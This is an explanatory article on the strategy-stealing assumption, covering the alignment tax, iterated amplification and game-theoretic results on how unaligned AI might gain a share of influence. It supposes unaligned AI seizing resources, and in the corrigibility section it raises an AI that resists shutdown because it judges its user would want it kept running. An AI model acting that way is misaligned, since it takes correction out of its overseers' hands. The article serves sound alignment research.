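# The strategy-stealing assumption and the demand that aligned AI stay competitive

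## What are strategy-stealing and competitive alignment?

The strategy-stealing assumption is a premise in arguments about who will shape the long-run future once AI systems do most of the world's important thinking. Paul Christiano named it in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) and introduced it with an example. Suppose humans control 99% of the world's resources, and unaligned AI, meaning AI that is trying to do something other than what its operators want, controls the other 1%. Will humans end up with 99% of the influence over the long-run future, or will the AI turn its 1% into a much larger share?

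Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, gave a hopeful but conditional answer. If the humans are divided into 99 groups, each holding about as much as the AI, and every group can gain influence as effectively as the AI can, the groups together should keep about 99% of the influence. This step draws on a theorem by Jessica Taylor about simplified games. The condition that every group can match the AI is the strategy-stealing assumption. Whatever plan an unaligned AI might follow to shape the distant future, a group of humans of about the same size must have a comparable plan that would gain them about as much flexible influence.

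"Size" here means the money, computers, land, factories, weapons and other resources a group can use to act on the world, rather than how many people it has. The human groups also have AI systems of their own, so the comparison is between an unaligned AI and people whose AI works for them.

### Flexible influence

Flexible influence consists of resources and power that people can hold now and decide later how to use. Savings are one example. A couple who don't know where they will want to live in twenty years can still save money now and later buy a house in whichever town they choose.

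The qualification matters because humans do not yet know what they want in the long run. People disagree about what a good society would look like, and hardly anyone has a considered view on what to do with other planets. An AI with a fixed goal can start working towards it at once. The assumption requires only that humans keep pace with the AI in gathering the means to pursue their goals, and they can decide on those goals later. If it required humans to pursue a settled aim as efficiently as the AI pursues its own, it would fail immediately because they do not have one.

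Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, questioned in a comment on Christiano's post whether the means can really come before the ends. Dai pointed out that an unaligned AI plans towards its final goal, whereas the humans' AI has no final goal to plan towards, so the two cannot literally follow the same procedure. Christiano agreed that the assumption requires good plans for having a long-term impact to translate into good plans for acquiring flexible influence. The humans' AI would look for a strategy that is good for its user. Even if it understood nothing about the user, it should do no worse than an AI looking for a strategy useful to a wide variety of long-term goals.

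The word "stealing" comes from game theory. The classic argument about board games such as Hex supposes that the second player has a winning strategy, then shows that the first player could have used it instead, without watching the opponent and copying the moves. The word misled Dai at first, as it misleads many readers. Dai worried that an unaligned AI might follow a plan too obscure for the humans' AI to observe or understand, and suggested "strategy matching" as a better name. Christiano replied that the humans' AI would use whatever procedure the unaligned AI had used to find its plan. For example, suppose an unaligned AI works out that some neglected mineral will be valuable in thirty years, and quietly buys the mines. Even if the humans' AI doesn't notice the purchases, it will find the same opportunity, or another worth about as much, if it searches the same world equally well.

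### Aligned AI

The argument therefore depends on humans having AI that works for them. It relies on a definition from Christiano (2018). *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* defines an AI as aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. Christiano compares such an AI to a human assistant who is doing their best. The assistant may buy apples for an employer who prefers oranges, but still counts as aligned because they were trying to get what the employer wanted. An aligned AI can likewise misunderstand an instruction, miss a harmful side effect, or even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one.

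The definition is narrower than some others in use, and Christiano called it extremely imprecise. "Trying" is hard to apply to a machine, because a system's motives cannot simply be inferred from its training objective. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, yet few people try to maximise it. "What the operator wants" is even harder to apply, because a person's preferences on reflection, meaning what they would want after adequate thought and information, may differ a good deal from what they say now.

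That difference came up again in the exchange with Dai, who saw a tension between Christiano's hopes for corrigibility, an AI's disposition to leave its operators in control, informed and able to correct it, and for success in a long competition. An AI that defers to people's short-term preferences will also defer to their mistakes, while a rival without that constraint plans decades ahead. Christiano answered that "short-term preference" meant something closer to "make me money, and then make sure that I remain in control" of the company and its profits than to an order like "start a car company". "Control" meant what the person would understand by it on reflection. A user may want the AI to collect resources that will turn out to be valuable without knowing which ones those are. This part of the vocabulary has arguably never been as settled as the rest. Several readers found the terms hard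 to follow, and Christiano conceded having used "narrow" and "short-term" inconsistently in earlier posts.

### The cost of alignment

Christiano's definition of alignment covers an AI's motives but not its ability. An aligned AI might be slow, expensive or weak, just as a loyal assistant can be of little use. The strategy-stealing argument requires more than loyalty, so it also uses terms for how much slower, more expensive or weaker alignment makes an AI.

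The alignment tax is what developers lose by building an aligned system instead of the best unaligned one. The loss can be money, but according to the Alignment Forum's reference entry on the *alignment tax*, it also includes extra developer time, extra computation and reduced performance. At one extreme in the entry, there is no tax, so an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one and nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. At the other, aligning a system destroys all of its usefulness, so the only choice is between unaligned AI and no benefit from AI at all. The actual tax is presumably somewhere in between.

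An alignment method is competitive when its tax is small enough that the resulting systems keep pace with unaligned ones. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, found "competitiveness" a murky concept and split it in two:

- **Training competitiveness** is about producing the system. A method has it if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could afford to use the method without throwing the whole lead away.
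- **Performance competitiveness** is about the finished product. A method has it if the resulting system can do the jobs for which people want advanced AI.

Safety measures can make a product harder to produce or less useful once it is sold. A car manufacturer that crash-tests every prototype might sell a car as fast as anyone else's, but two years late. Another might launch on time with a device that limits the car to 80 kilometres an hour. Similarly, an AI developer could make its system slower and more expensive to produce by hiring thousands of people to check training data, or make its assistant less useful by having it stop to ask permission before each small step.

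Hubinger gives doing nothing as an example of a proposal that is safe but useless. A team that builds no advanced AI causes no catastrophe, but it also leaves the world as it would have been without the team.

The strategy-stealing assumption can hold only if a group of humans with aligned AI is roughly as capable as an unaligned AI with the same resources. Only a competitive alignment method would give them AI that capable. Researchers who rely on the assumption therefore require a method to have a small alignment tax before they count it as a solution.

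### Iterated amplification

The requirement developed within Christiano's research programme on iterated amplification. Ajeya Cotra's guest post on the proposal, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, describes the problem amplification addresses. Developers can train an AI to imitate a human expert, which is fairly safe but limits the AI to roughly what the expert can do. Or they can reward it for results and let it find its own methods, which allows superhuman skill but risks disaster if the reward is even slightly wrong.

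Iterated amplification is meant to produce superhuman skill through imitation. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) tested a version in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* in which a human breaks a question into smaller ones, passes those to copies of the AI, and combines the replies into an answer. The AI then learns to predict this team's answers. At first the AI's replies are random, so the human works alone and can answer only easy questions, which the AI learns to answer. With the AI's help on easy questions, the human can answer slightly harder ones, and the AI learns those next. As this process repeats, the team stays slightly ahead of the AI. If all goes well, the final system approximates what an enormous team of copies of the human would have done, without anyone having to write a formula for what counts as a good answer.

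Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 nodes, and compared it with ordinary training on the correct answers. Amplification learned the tasks with at worst a modest slowdown. It needed about twice as much computation per question because the team had to generate each training answer, though they kept the clock time equal by doing that work on a parallel machine. It also needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to break a question up, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct examples. This is evidence of a low alignment tax in training, but only for puzzles with known solutions. A hand-written program stood in for the human, and the researchers said the results don't show whether people can break up interesting real-world tasks at all.

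That gap matters most for performance. Cotra says the aim is to match the time and resources that conventionally trained systems use at runtime, which seems reasonable because the end product is just another trained model. Cotra leaves the cost of training as an open question. According to Hubinger, whether the finished system is good enough depends on whether people can always split a hard task into easier ones. If some problems can be solved only through flashes of insight that no group could reproduce, amplification will fall short on them. Hubinger also expected the training to be competitive for work such as general decision-making, but not for fine motor control.

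When a LessWrong reader asked whether Iterated Amplification was still being pursued as an alignment paradigm, Christiano replied that it remained a plausible way to train superhuman systems but had never been fully worked out. Models trained this way seemed to be limited in what they could do, which prompted a successor called imitative generalization that rests on very similar assumptions. The question of competitiveness applies to any alignment proposal, not just these two, and Hubinger's overview covers the tax on eleven.

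### Three claims under one name

The word "assumption" has confused people as much as "stealing" has. Dai first read it as implicit advice that researchers should work on whatever would make the assumption true. Christiano had meant only a premise granted for the sake of argument, and gave the example, "Under a strategy-stealing assumption, this AI would result in an OK outcome." Dai then noticed that even this example needs a further premise, since a fair share of influence might not lead to an OK outcome. People who use the phrase can therefore mean the advice, the premise, or the premise combined with this further one.

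They may mean that the assumption is true, and groups of humans with aligned AI can match whatever an unaligned AI of the same size does. This is a claim about the world that can become true or false as technology changes. If every known way of aligning an AI halved its abilities, the claim would be false today but might become true after ten years of good research.

They may mean that researchers should try to make the assumption true. Someone can accept this goal while thinking the assumption is false today, and Christiano said he would welcome a separate name for the goal. Dai observed that the advice is good only if the goal is worthwhile and not too hard to reach. Otherwise, researchers would do better to work on something else, such as getting governments to coordinate against unaligned AI, or building a lead so large that no unaligned AI could ever arise. In the talk *Can goodness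 compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that strategy-stealing could fail even after engineers have solved alignment, because good values may be worse at competing than "locust-like" values that favor growth and power for their own sake.

Or they may mean that influence in proportion to resources would be good enough. This reading depends heavily on the 99% in Christiano's picture. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI podcast AXRP, Christiano described the stereotypical bad case as a compromise between paperclips, which the AI wants, and human flourishing. A compromise of 99 to 1 in humans' favor might suit people very well. But the assumption only preserves the shares that the parties start with. If unaligned systems already held 60% of the world's resources, the assumption could be entirely true and still leave humans with 40%. It also doesn't determine how people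 divide their share, so someone who starts with almost nothing has no assurance of more later.

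## What does the game theory prove?

John Nash devised the original strategy-stealing proof, for the game Hex, around 1949. The mathematics behind Christiano's 99% comes from Jessica Taylor's theorem about many players who divide a fixed total. Both results depend on symmetry. If two players have the same options, any strategy that works for one would work equally well for the other.

### Stealing a strategy in Hex

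Two people play Hex on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells. Red owns two opposite edges and Blue owns the other two. They take turns placing a stone on an empty cell, with Red going first, and whoever connects their own two edges with an unbroken chain of stones wins. A full board always contains a winning chain for exactly one player, so the game cannot end in a draw. In a finite game with no draws and no hidden information, one player must have a winning strategy, a plan that wins against every possible reply.

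Suppose that player is Blue. Red can then do the following:

1. Place a stone anywhere, and from then on ignore it.
2. Pretend to be the second player, and answer each of Blue's moves as Blue's winning strategy would, with the board reflected so that the edges match.
3. If the strategy ever calls for the cell where the ignored stone already sits, place a stone on any other empty cell and ignore that one instead.

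Red is now following a winning strategy with one extra stone on the board. An extra stone of your own never hurts in Hex, so Red wins. But we assumed that Blue wins whatever Red does, and they cannot both win. So Blue has no winning strategy, which means Red has one.

The same reasoning works for noughts and crosses, but because that game can end in a draw, it shows only that the second player cannot force a win.

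The proof needs a symmetric game in which an extra move never hurts. Extra moves never hurt in Go because players may pass. Black moves first, so if White had a winning strategy on an empty board, Black could pass and then use that strategy. Since the 1930s, though, White has typically received extra points, called komi, to make up for moving second. If komi is 7.5 points, White wins with a strategy that never leaves it more than 5 points behind on the board. Black could use the same strategy and also finish 5 points behind, but would lose because Black gets no komi. Several objections to the assumption about AI similarly describe a plan that works for the AI but fails for humans who copy it, because the two start out different.

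The argument fails for chess because an extra move can hurt. Players cannot pass, and in some positions, known as zugzwang, every available move makes things worse. In a position that Philidor published in 1777, Black wants to keep the rook beside the king but has to move it away because it is Black's turn. White therefore can't count on having a safe move to waste in order to act as the second player. Claude Shannon showed that a rule allowing passes would repair the argument. If White has a winning first move, White plays it. If not, White passes, and Black faces the same position with no winning move either, so White could always get at least a draw.

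Even where the proof works, it shows that a winning strategy exists without giving any of its moves. Researchers used computer search to find the winning openings on Hex boards up to 9 by 9. *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive* (Bodwin and Grossman, 2019) examines whether finding the moves is hard or the proof merely leaves them out. One of its examples takes any difficult game without draws and adds a rule that the first player chooses which side to play. The first player can win by choosing the side with the winning strategy, but identifying that side requires solving the original game.

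Bodwin and Grossman proved that the difficulty also occurs in less contrived games. They studied a class of games, including Hex, in which players take turns claiming items and the first to complete a winning set wins. Finding the best opening move in this class is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Individual games in the class may still be easy, but in general, people can know that a winning plan exists and have no practical way to find it. Christiano's argument has the same gap, and relies on the humans' AI being good enough at searching to find the plan.

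### Dividing a fixed total

In Hex, two players take turns and one wins everything. The real future may have many players who act at the same time and each end up with a share. Taylor analysed a game closer to this, the symmetric unit-sum game. Each of *n* players chooses an action from the same list without seeing what the others choose. Their actions, together with some fact about the world that they may not know, determine each player's share. No share is negative, and the shares add up to one.

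Suppose 100 settlers each choose between an eastern and a western valley. The weather, which is the unknown fact, determines how much of the year's harvest comes from each valley. The settlers in each valley divide its harvest equally, and if one valley is empty, its harvest goes to the settlers in the other. A settler's share depends on where everyone goes, but not on who the settler is.

Symmetry means that if players trade places and take their actions with them, their shares move with them too. Taylor's formula for this contains a common slip. Ham (2013), in *Notions of Symmetry for Finite Strategic-Form Games*, found the same slip in a 1986 paper by the economists Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin, and showed that with three or more players the incorrect formula forces everyone to receive the same payoff. In a unit-sum game, every player would then get 1/*n* whatever they did. Taylor's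 proofs use the ordinary meaning of symmetry, so the slip does not affect them.

Players can form coalitions. A coalition's policy assigns probabilities to its members' joint actions, so they can coordinate even when they act at random, for instance by all following the same coin flip. Separate coalitions randomize independently. Taylor asked what share a coalition can guarantee itself on average, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be.

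Theorem 1 is that in some of these games, a bare majority can take nearly everything. Suppose 100 players each name a number from 1 to 1,000, and those who name the most popular number split a prize equally. Fifty-one of the players secretly draw a number at random and all name it, so their number always wins. Each of the other 49 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of naming it too, and would then get at most 1/52 of the prize, because at least 52 players would share it. Together, the 49 can expect less than 0.1% of the prize. With a long enough list of numbers, the majority's expected share can be made as close to 100% as desired.

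So no strategy can protect a minority in every symmetric game. This would matter a great deal if unaligned AIs held 51% of the resources and acted together, but it doesn't threaten humans who hold 99%.

The majority in this example needs a secret that all its members share. *Synchronous vs. asynchronous coalitions in multiplayer games, with applications to guts poker* (Buck, Babyak and colleagues, 2024) studies a smaller game that shows how much such a secret can be worth. Three players each choose "one" or "two", and if one player differs from the other two, that player pays 1 to each of them. Two partners can secretly flip a coin and both choose "one" on heads and "two" on tails. The third player then differs from them half the time and loses 1 per round on average. If the partners randomise separately, they cannot force any gain, even if they agree on the probabilities beforehand.

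Secrecy is useless if the payments are reversed and the two matching players each pay the odd one out. The partners then choose different numbers, so the third player has to match one of them and pay.

### Copying the rival

Christiano's argument relies on Theorem 2. Let *k* be a whole number greater than 1. A coalition that contains at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players, and knows everyone else's policies, can secure at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the total on average, whatever the unknown fact is. With 99 of 100 players, *k* is 100, so the coalition can secure at least 99% on average.

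To prove the result for 99 settlers against one, suppose the rival will go east with probability 70% and west with probability 30%. Each of the 99 uses the same probabilities and makes a separate random draw. All 100 settlers then follow the same strategy, so by symmetry they all expect the same share. The shares add up to one, so each settler expects 1/100, and the 99 together expect 99/100.

The 99 don't need to know anything about the weather. If the rival has an excellent forecast and goes east because the west will be dry, they can follow without seeing the forecast, and everyone gets 1%. Taylor wanted to know whether AI systems with human values could get a large share of the universe without accurate beliefs about the world. In this game they can, because copying the rival's policy lets them benefit from whatever the rival knows.

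The separate draws are essential. Suppose the valleys are equally good and the rival chooses by flipping a coin. If the 99 flip a single coin and all go to the same valley, then half the time the rival is alone in the other valley and gets half the harvest. Its average share rises from 1% to 25.5%.

When the rival is a coalition, the majority divides itself into groups of the rival's size. For example, a majority of 80 players facing a rival coalition of 20 forms four groups of 20, and each group draws its joint action from the rival's policy. All five groups are then in the same situation, so each expects a fifth of the total, and the majority expects four fifths. In general, a majority with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players can form *k* − 1 such groups. Together with the rival, that makes *k* groups with equal expected shares, so the rival can expect at most 1/*k*. If the remaining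 players belong to several coalitions, the proof treats them as one.

Sometimes the division leaves players over. Sixty players facing a coalition of 40 can form only one group of 40, with 20 left over who may do anything. The one group matches the rival, and the theorem guarantees the 60 only half of the total. The guarantee therefore rises in steps:

| Majority's share of the players | Guaranteed share of the total |
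|---|---|
| 51% | 50% |
| 60% | 50% |
| 66% | 50% |
| 67% | 66.7% |
| 74% | 66.7% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 99% | 99% |

A majority of 66% of the players can fall 16 percentage points short of its proportional share. The guarantee rises in steps that are tiny for very large majorities, so a majority of between 98% and 99% is guaranteed to come within 0.04 points of its proportional share.

### The five-player colour game

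A majority can lose a symmetric zero-sum game, one in which all players' gains and losses cancel. A reader of Taylor's post found an example, and another reader simplified it. The first reader had at first thought that a majority of 60% could do better than half by using the leftover players cleverly. That reader had pointed out that subtracting 1/*n* from every share makes the game zero-sum, and that Theorem 2 then seemed to show only that a majority need not lose.

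Five players each choose red or blue. Those who chose the more common colour each pay 1, and the others split the money equally. If all five choose the same colour, nobody pays. Two players form a pair, and one chooses red and the other blue. The other three form a trio and can even see the pair's choices before making their own.

If the whole trio chooses blue, there are four blues and one red. The red player is in the pair and gains 4, while the other member of the pair loses 1, so the pair gains 3 overall and the trio loses 3.

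The trio does better by splitting. If two choose blue and one chooses red, there are three blues and two reds, so each blue loses 1 and each red gains 1.5. The trio loses 2 and gains 1.5, for a net loss of 0.5. Choosing two reds and one blue gives the same result, so the trio loses at least 0.5 whatever it chooses.

Adding 1 to every player's result and dividing by 5 turns this back into a unit-sum game. The trio's total goes from −0.5 to 2.5, and then to 0.5. So 60% of the players get 50% of the total, exactly what Theorem 2 guarantees, and no strategy could improve the guarantee for all symmetric games.

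The trio loses because of its third player. The other two members can split between red and blue, as the rival pair does, which puts the two pairs on equal terms. The third player then has to join one of the colours, making it the more common one, and pays 1. The winners, one from each pair, divide that money, so half of it goes to the rival pair.

The game extends to larger coalitions by adding colours. If the rival coalition has *m* members, there are *m* colours, and each member chooses a different one. Suppose the majority can make *q* full sets of *m* players, with some left over. The *q* sets and the rival divide the leftover players' losses equally, and in the unit-sum version the rival gets 1/(*q* + 1) of the total. For example, 17 players against 3 can make five sets of three, with two players left over. The 17 get 5/6 of the total, or 83.3%, although they are 85% of the players.

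The theorem also treats a coalition as a single unit that cares only about its total payoff, so it gives no reason for individual members to stay. In the colour game, two of the trio could break away, choose red and blue, and keep their winnings of 0.5, leaving the third to lose 1 alone.

### What the theorem needs

Theorem 2 holds under four conditions:

- The game is symmetric, so a group that copies the rival's actions gets the rival's results.
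- The total is fixed, so one player's gain is always a loss to the others.
- The majority knows the rival's policy. It needs the probabilities, though it does not have to see how the rival's random draws come out.
- Each group within the majority can coordinate as well as the rival coalition does.

Copying a rival's strategy only makes the groups equally well off. Their shares are large because the total is fixed. If settlers could burn the crops, a majority that copied a rival who burned them would be as well off as the rival, but everyone might go hungry.

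Another result from game theory removes the need to know the rival's policy, which looks especially demanding. Every finite symmetric game has an equilibrium in which all players use the same policy and none can gain by changing theirs alone. Buck and colleagues observe that all but one of the players can therefore adopt that policy and hold the last one to a fair share or less, without knowing what that player will do. But they need to know the payoffs to work out the equilibrium, so the 99 settlers would have to know the weather.

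These proofs cover a majority that doesn't know the rival's plan, or one that doesn't know the relevant facts about the world, but not one that knows neither. Suppose only one of a thousand valleys is fertile, and only the rival knows which. If ninety-nine settlers each choose a valley at random, they will all miss the fertile one about 90% of the time. An unaligned AI that understood the world better than anyone else and hid its plans would put humans in this position.

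Knowing the rival's policy is especially valuable when a team coordinates badly. *The Duality Gap for Two-Team Zero-Sum Games* (Schulman and Vazirani, 2017) measures how much a team gains by committing to its strategy last, after seeing the other team's probabilities. If both teams coordinate perfectly, each acts like a single player, and committing last gives no advantage.

Committing last can be worth nearly the full range of payoffs if the members of each team have to randomise separately. In one of Schulman and Vazirani's games, every player chooses heads or tails, and a team whose members all agree beats a team whose members don't. If both teams agree internally, one team wins when their choices match and the other wins when they differ. A team that commits first can guarantee agreement by having everyone choose heads, but the rival can then pick the side that beats heads. If its members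 flip separate coins, they will often disagree. Payoffs run from −1 to 1, so committing last could be worth at most 2. It is worth 1 for teams of two and about 1.996 for teams of ten.

Theorem 2 gives the majority the advantage of this last position and requires coordination only within groups the size of the rival. Taylor considered the weaker coordination requirement important because of spying. A small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the large one can spy on it, because a large coalition has more members who might leak. A large majority therefore cannot count on keeping a shared random number secret, as Theorem 1 requires. In Theorem 2, each group needs to keep secrets only as well as the rival does. But the same imbalance makes it harder for the majority to learn the rival's policy.

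Taylor's other caveat was that useful actions depend on context. "Go east" means the same thing to every settler, but "plough the field next to my house" refers to a different field for each. A mining company in Chile cannot copy a rival in Canada by digging in the same place. Taylor suggested treating an action as a way of turning one's own circumstances into a plan for gathering resources. The majority would then copy the rival's method of planning, much as Christiano later proposed in reply to Dai. Taylor said it was not obvious how to interpret another agent's policy as such a method, and left the problem open.

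The theorem is also about expected shares. Suppose 100 players hold a fair lottery in which the winner takes everything. The game is symmetric, and 99 of the players together have an expected share of 99%, but they also have a 1% chance of ending up with nothing. The theorem does not distinguish this from a certain 99%, even though the difference would matter to someone worried about losing the whole future.

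*Disentangling Perspectives On Strategy-Stealing in AI Safety*, a 2021 Alignment Forum post, concluded that these results only weakly support Christiano's argument about the real world. It objected that Theorem 1 holds for a very specific kind of game, and that Theorem 2 assumes a coalition of a certain size and prior knowledge of the other players' strategies. It recommended keeping strategy-stealing as a source of intuitions about competition and mostly discarding the formal game theory.

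The criticism of Theorem 1 barely weakens Christiano's argument, which requires only that humans keep their share, not that they take everyone else's. The condition on size matters little if humans start with 99%. But the objection about knowledge is serious, and so is the objection that both theorems assume symmetry. Christiano wrote that one can model the contest for the future as a symmetric game "if you squint kinda hard", and did not claim that the real world meets these conditions exactly.

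## Why might the argument hold for the real future?

Besides citing Taylor's theorem, Christiano gave an informal case for the strategy-stealing assumption, and admitted that it was not a clean argument. It was meant to make the assumption plausible enough to start from while looking for ways it could fail. The case has five premises:

1. Groups with different preferences tend, in the long run, to reach efficient outcomes, meaning that no available change would please all of them.
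2. What people do now hardly affects which outcomes are possible.
3. What people do now therefore matters mainly because it changes how much weight each group's preferences carry.
4. Preferences carry weight largely because those who hold them control resources.
5. An aligned AI can gather resources just as an unaligned one does, and pay the gains into a different account.

If premises 1 and 2 are true, the total to be shared is roughly fixed. If premises 4 and 5 are true, groups with equal resources are roughly interchangeable. The real future would then look something like Taylor's games.

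### Will the outcome be efficient?

Christiano expects the future to approach a state in which one agent can gain only if another loses, because agents who can see a change that all of them would prefer have a reason to make it. Suppose two neighbours share a garden, and one wants flowers while the other wants vegetables. If they leave a bed bare because they can't agree on who should weed it, both could gain by planting it. Once they have planted every bed, one can have more only if the other has less.

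Christiano called this "not obvious" because bargaining can fail. Wei Dai thought the premise amounted to the claim that coordination is easy, at least in the long run, and considered it quite possible that coordination is hard, especially across a whole universe.

Carlsmith gives the example of a race to colonise space, in which everyone burns resources to arrive first although everyone would prefer to go slower. In a simple economic model of such a race, several equal parties compete for a galaxy, and each wins a share in proportion to what it spends. With two parties, each does best by spending a quarter of the galaxy's value. Each wins half of the galaxy, but together they spend half of its value. With 100 parties, the total spent rises to 99%.

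But the shares are still equal. If 99 of the 100 parties are human, humans win 99% of the galaxy, as the strategy-stealing argument implies, although the race uses up almost everything they gain. Premise 1 can therefore fail without giving the AI a larger share.

Carlsmith separates this kind of waste from failures of strategy-stealing. All the parties dislike the waste, so they have a reason to coordinate to avoid it, and better technology may help them do so. Strategy-stealing fails when competition favours some values over others, which can happen without any waste. The two problems can combine, because a party that likes burning resources for its own sake has no reason to agree to stop.

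### Do present actions change what is possible?

According to Christiano, what people can achieve in the long run depends mostly on facts about distant stars, which nobody can influence yet. People could reach more resources by settling space sooner, but present decisions change the date of settlement by decades, while astronomical events take billions of years. If the resources within reach dwindled steadily over a billion years, a fifty-year delay would put about 0.000005% of them out of reach.

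This is a good reason for humanity as a whole not to hurry, but a weaker one for a single party in a race, because a fifty-year delay could barely change the total and still determine who gets most of it.

Extinction is the large exception, because it would rule out nearly everything people might want from the future. Christiano names it as the other way in which present actions matter. Premise 3 is therefore about futures in which humanity survives.

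Dai had a stranger worry about leaving the big decisions until later. Some of them might have to be made before humans have done too much thinking, however long that thinking takes. This worry comes from speculation about bargaining with civilisations too far away to contact, where each side can only reason about what the other would do. What one side has already worked out might affect the bargain, so it might be unsafe for humans to do a vast amount of thinking to win a race for resources before making these decisions. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, replied that only thinking relevant to such bargains should matter, so designing a better cooling system for computers, for example, should be harmless.

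### Does influence come from resources that anyone can gather?

Money is the easiest case for premises 4 and 5. Carlsmith imagines a utilitarian competing with an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. The utilitarian can do everything the AI does until the very end, when the AI turns its resources into paperclips and the utilitarian uses theirs to create happiness.

*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* makes the same point with a hedge fund that mistakenly gives a tenth of its money to a rival. If the fund divides the rest among nine smaller funds that invest as the rival does, it should keep 90% of the total on average.

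The fund has to understand what the rival is doing and be able to do it too. Learning that the rival trained a machine learning model on old market data doesn't help if the fund has no competent engineers. If the fund also had the rival's code and data, it could run the same program without competent engineers.

Small differences in ability compound over time. If an unaligned AI starts with 1% of the world's wealth and grows it by 10% a year, while humans grow theirs by 5%, the AI will have half of all wealth after about 99 years. Premise 5 therefore has to be almost exactly true for a long time, or humans have to use their early advantage to stop the AI.

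Humans don't need to copy everything an AI does, though. The essay points out that an AI with 10% of the world's influence might use it to make paperclips. Humans would lose that 10%, but this would not help the AI take the other 90%.

Some strategies give influence to other people. A trader who prefers to do business with people of the same faith makes that group richer. Traders of another faith can do the same, but it works as well only if their faith is at least as common. Christiano concluded that a majority can steal such strategies from a minority, but not the other way around.

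This seems to favour humans if they hold 99% of the world's resources, but only to the extent that humans share values with one another. A million copies of an AI might all want exactly the same thing, while humans belong to thousands of faiths and parties. Each of these groups could be smaller than the AI's faction, even though humans are the majority overall.

Christiano's other exception is a parliament with obscure rules. Suppose the rules let only the members from one region delay any bill. The other members can't copy this tactic, however clever they are. But they might be able to set up a different parliament whose rules favour nobody, so strategy-stealing could still work for whole groups that keep this option open. Christiano was unsure whether it would work even then.

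Christiano noted that in practice a large coalition of humans could also stop a minority from doing something bad, instead of copying it.

### Must humans copy the AI?

As Christiano told Dai, humans need not watch the unaligned AI and imitate it. Imitation would often be a terrible strategy. Suppose two equally good laboratories are racing to patent the same drug. If one waits to see what the other files and then files the same thing, it gets nothing. But it always had a strategy as good as its rival's, which was to research as fast as it could and file as soon as it was ready.

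The objection that a copier is always one move behind is true of copying, but it doesn't refute the assumption, which requires only that an equally good strategy exists.

Humans would still have to find that strategy in time. A laboratory that doesn't know it is in a race may see no reason to hurry, and humans who don't know that an unaligned AI exists may not use a defence available to them.

*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* puts more emphasis on understanding the rival. It describes research into the internal workings of AI systems as a way for humans to learn the systems' strategies and use them. But it also says that a very competent fund might need only the guidance "do the best thing to make money", which is closer to Christiano's hope.

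### Can an AI defer to people and still keep up?

Dai objected that a deferential AI will also defer to people's mistakes, which led to a long argument in the comments on Christiano's post. Dai expected those mistakes to do the most harm when there are unaligned AIs to exploit them.

For example, a user may overlook the value of a strategic location, a reputation or a technology that takes a long time to develop. Christiano answered that if the user expects that whatever other agents are gathering will prove more useful, the AI serves the user better by gathering it too.

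Dai replied with an example from chess. Someone playing against a superhuman program may know that it is taking the better positions and still not know how to respond. The only remedy is to let another program choose every move, with the sole aim of winning.

Christiano did not address the chess example, but the AI he had described comes close to Dai's remedy. It decides how to gain resources and keeps its user in control of them.

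Dai suspected that the proposal looked both safe and competitive because the meaning of "short-term preferences" kept changing. Some of Christiano's earlier posts described an AI with narrow aims, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. Such an AI sounds safe but won't win a contest for the future, while an AI told to acquire flexible influence might win but is harder to trust.

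Christiano replied that the narrow aims belonged to a training step in iterated amplification, in which the AI is not meant to exceed its overseer's abilities. But the AI that people finally use would have an even smarter AI as its overseer, and that overseer would know everything unaligned AIs know about which resources are useful.

Issa Rice, another reader, tried to clear up the confusion by listing six possible meanings of "short-term". Distinguishing two of them resolves most of it. A preference can be short-term because it concerns the near future, or because the person hasn't thought about it for long. Christiano meant only the first. In his view, the AI should do what the user would, after enough thought, want it to do next.

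Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, asked whether such an AI would feed people junk food, since they like the taste and avoid it only to protect their future health. Christiano said it would not, because people judge short-term outcomes partly by their consequences.

This answers the objection that deference and foresight contradict each other. An AI can serve a person's wishes about the next step and still look as far ahead as its rivals. But it has to act on its own estimate of what people would want after reflection. Dai pointed out that researchers first used "corrigible" for an AI that lets people switch it off. An AI that believed its user would, on reflection, want it to keep running might resist being switched off.

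Christiano responded that people may want to require the AI to stay correctable in every case, as a safeguard, even where they would not want this on reflection. That seems sensible, but it brings back some of Dai's original problem, because an AI that always stops when told to will also stop when the order is a mistake.

Christiano and Dai did not settle what "on reflection" means. Christiano thought that some idealised process of reflection was the best way to capture what people actually want, but that any particular process might fail, for example by making a person selfish. Dai added that the AI would have to learn the right way to reflect and begin with the right person's views. Christiano agreed that the AI would still have to be trying to do the right thing, and said the main way the plan could fail was if it wasn't. The objection about deference therefore leads back to the problem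 of aligning AI.

### Eleven ways the assumption could fail

Christiano concluded that the assumption "isn't really true", but is close enough to the truth that people can act as if it were and then study the exceptions. Readers of the forum were more doubtful. Twenty-three of them estimated the probability that the assumption is a good enough approximation to act on. The median was 28%, and only four gave a figure above 50%. They chose to take part, so the results reflect the opinion of some interested readers, not of experts in general.

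Rohin Shah, who reviewed the post for an alignment research newsletter, accepted the conclusion for a world in which humans have solved alignment, hold 99% of the resources and are not fighting among themselves, but was unsure how the world would get there. In the scenarios that usually worried Shah, people fail to solve alignment and deploy unaligned AIs anyway, and those AIs end up with most of the resources.

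Christiano listed eleven ways the assumption could fail and added a twelfth in the comments, that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time. The table gives the original eleven with Christiano's 2019 view of each.

| Possible failure | How it would happen | Christiano's view |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI alignment | People can build powerful AI, but can't make it work for them. | The most important failure |
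| 2. Value drift over generations | Later generations want different things. | The most important failure in the past, but not a large personal worry |
| 3. Other alignment problems | Institutions pursue their own agendas, and some values make for more effective institutions. | A real problem, but less worrying than AI alignment |
| 4. Human fragility | An AI threatens people's lives, which an aligned AI has to protect. | A big extra liability, though extreme defences could work |
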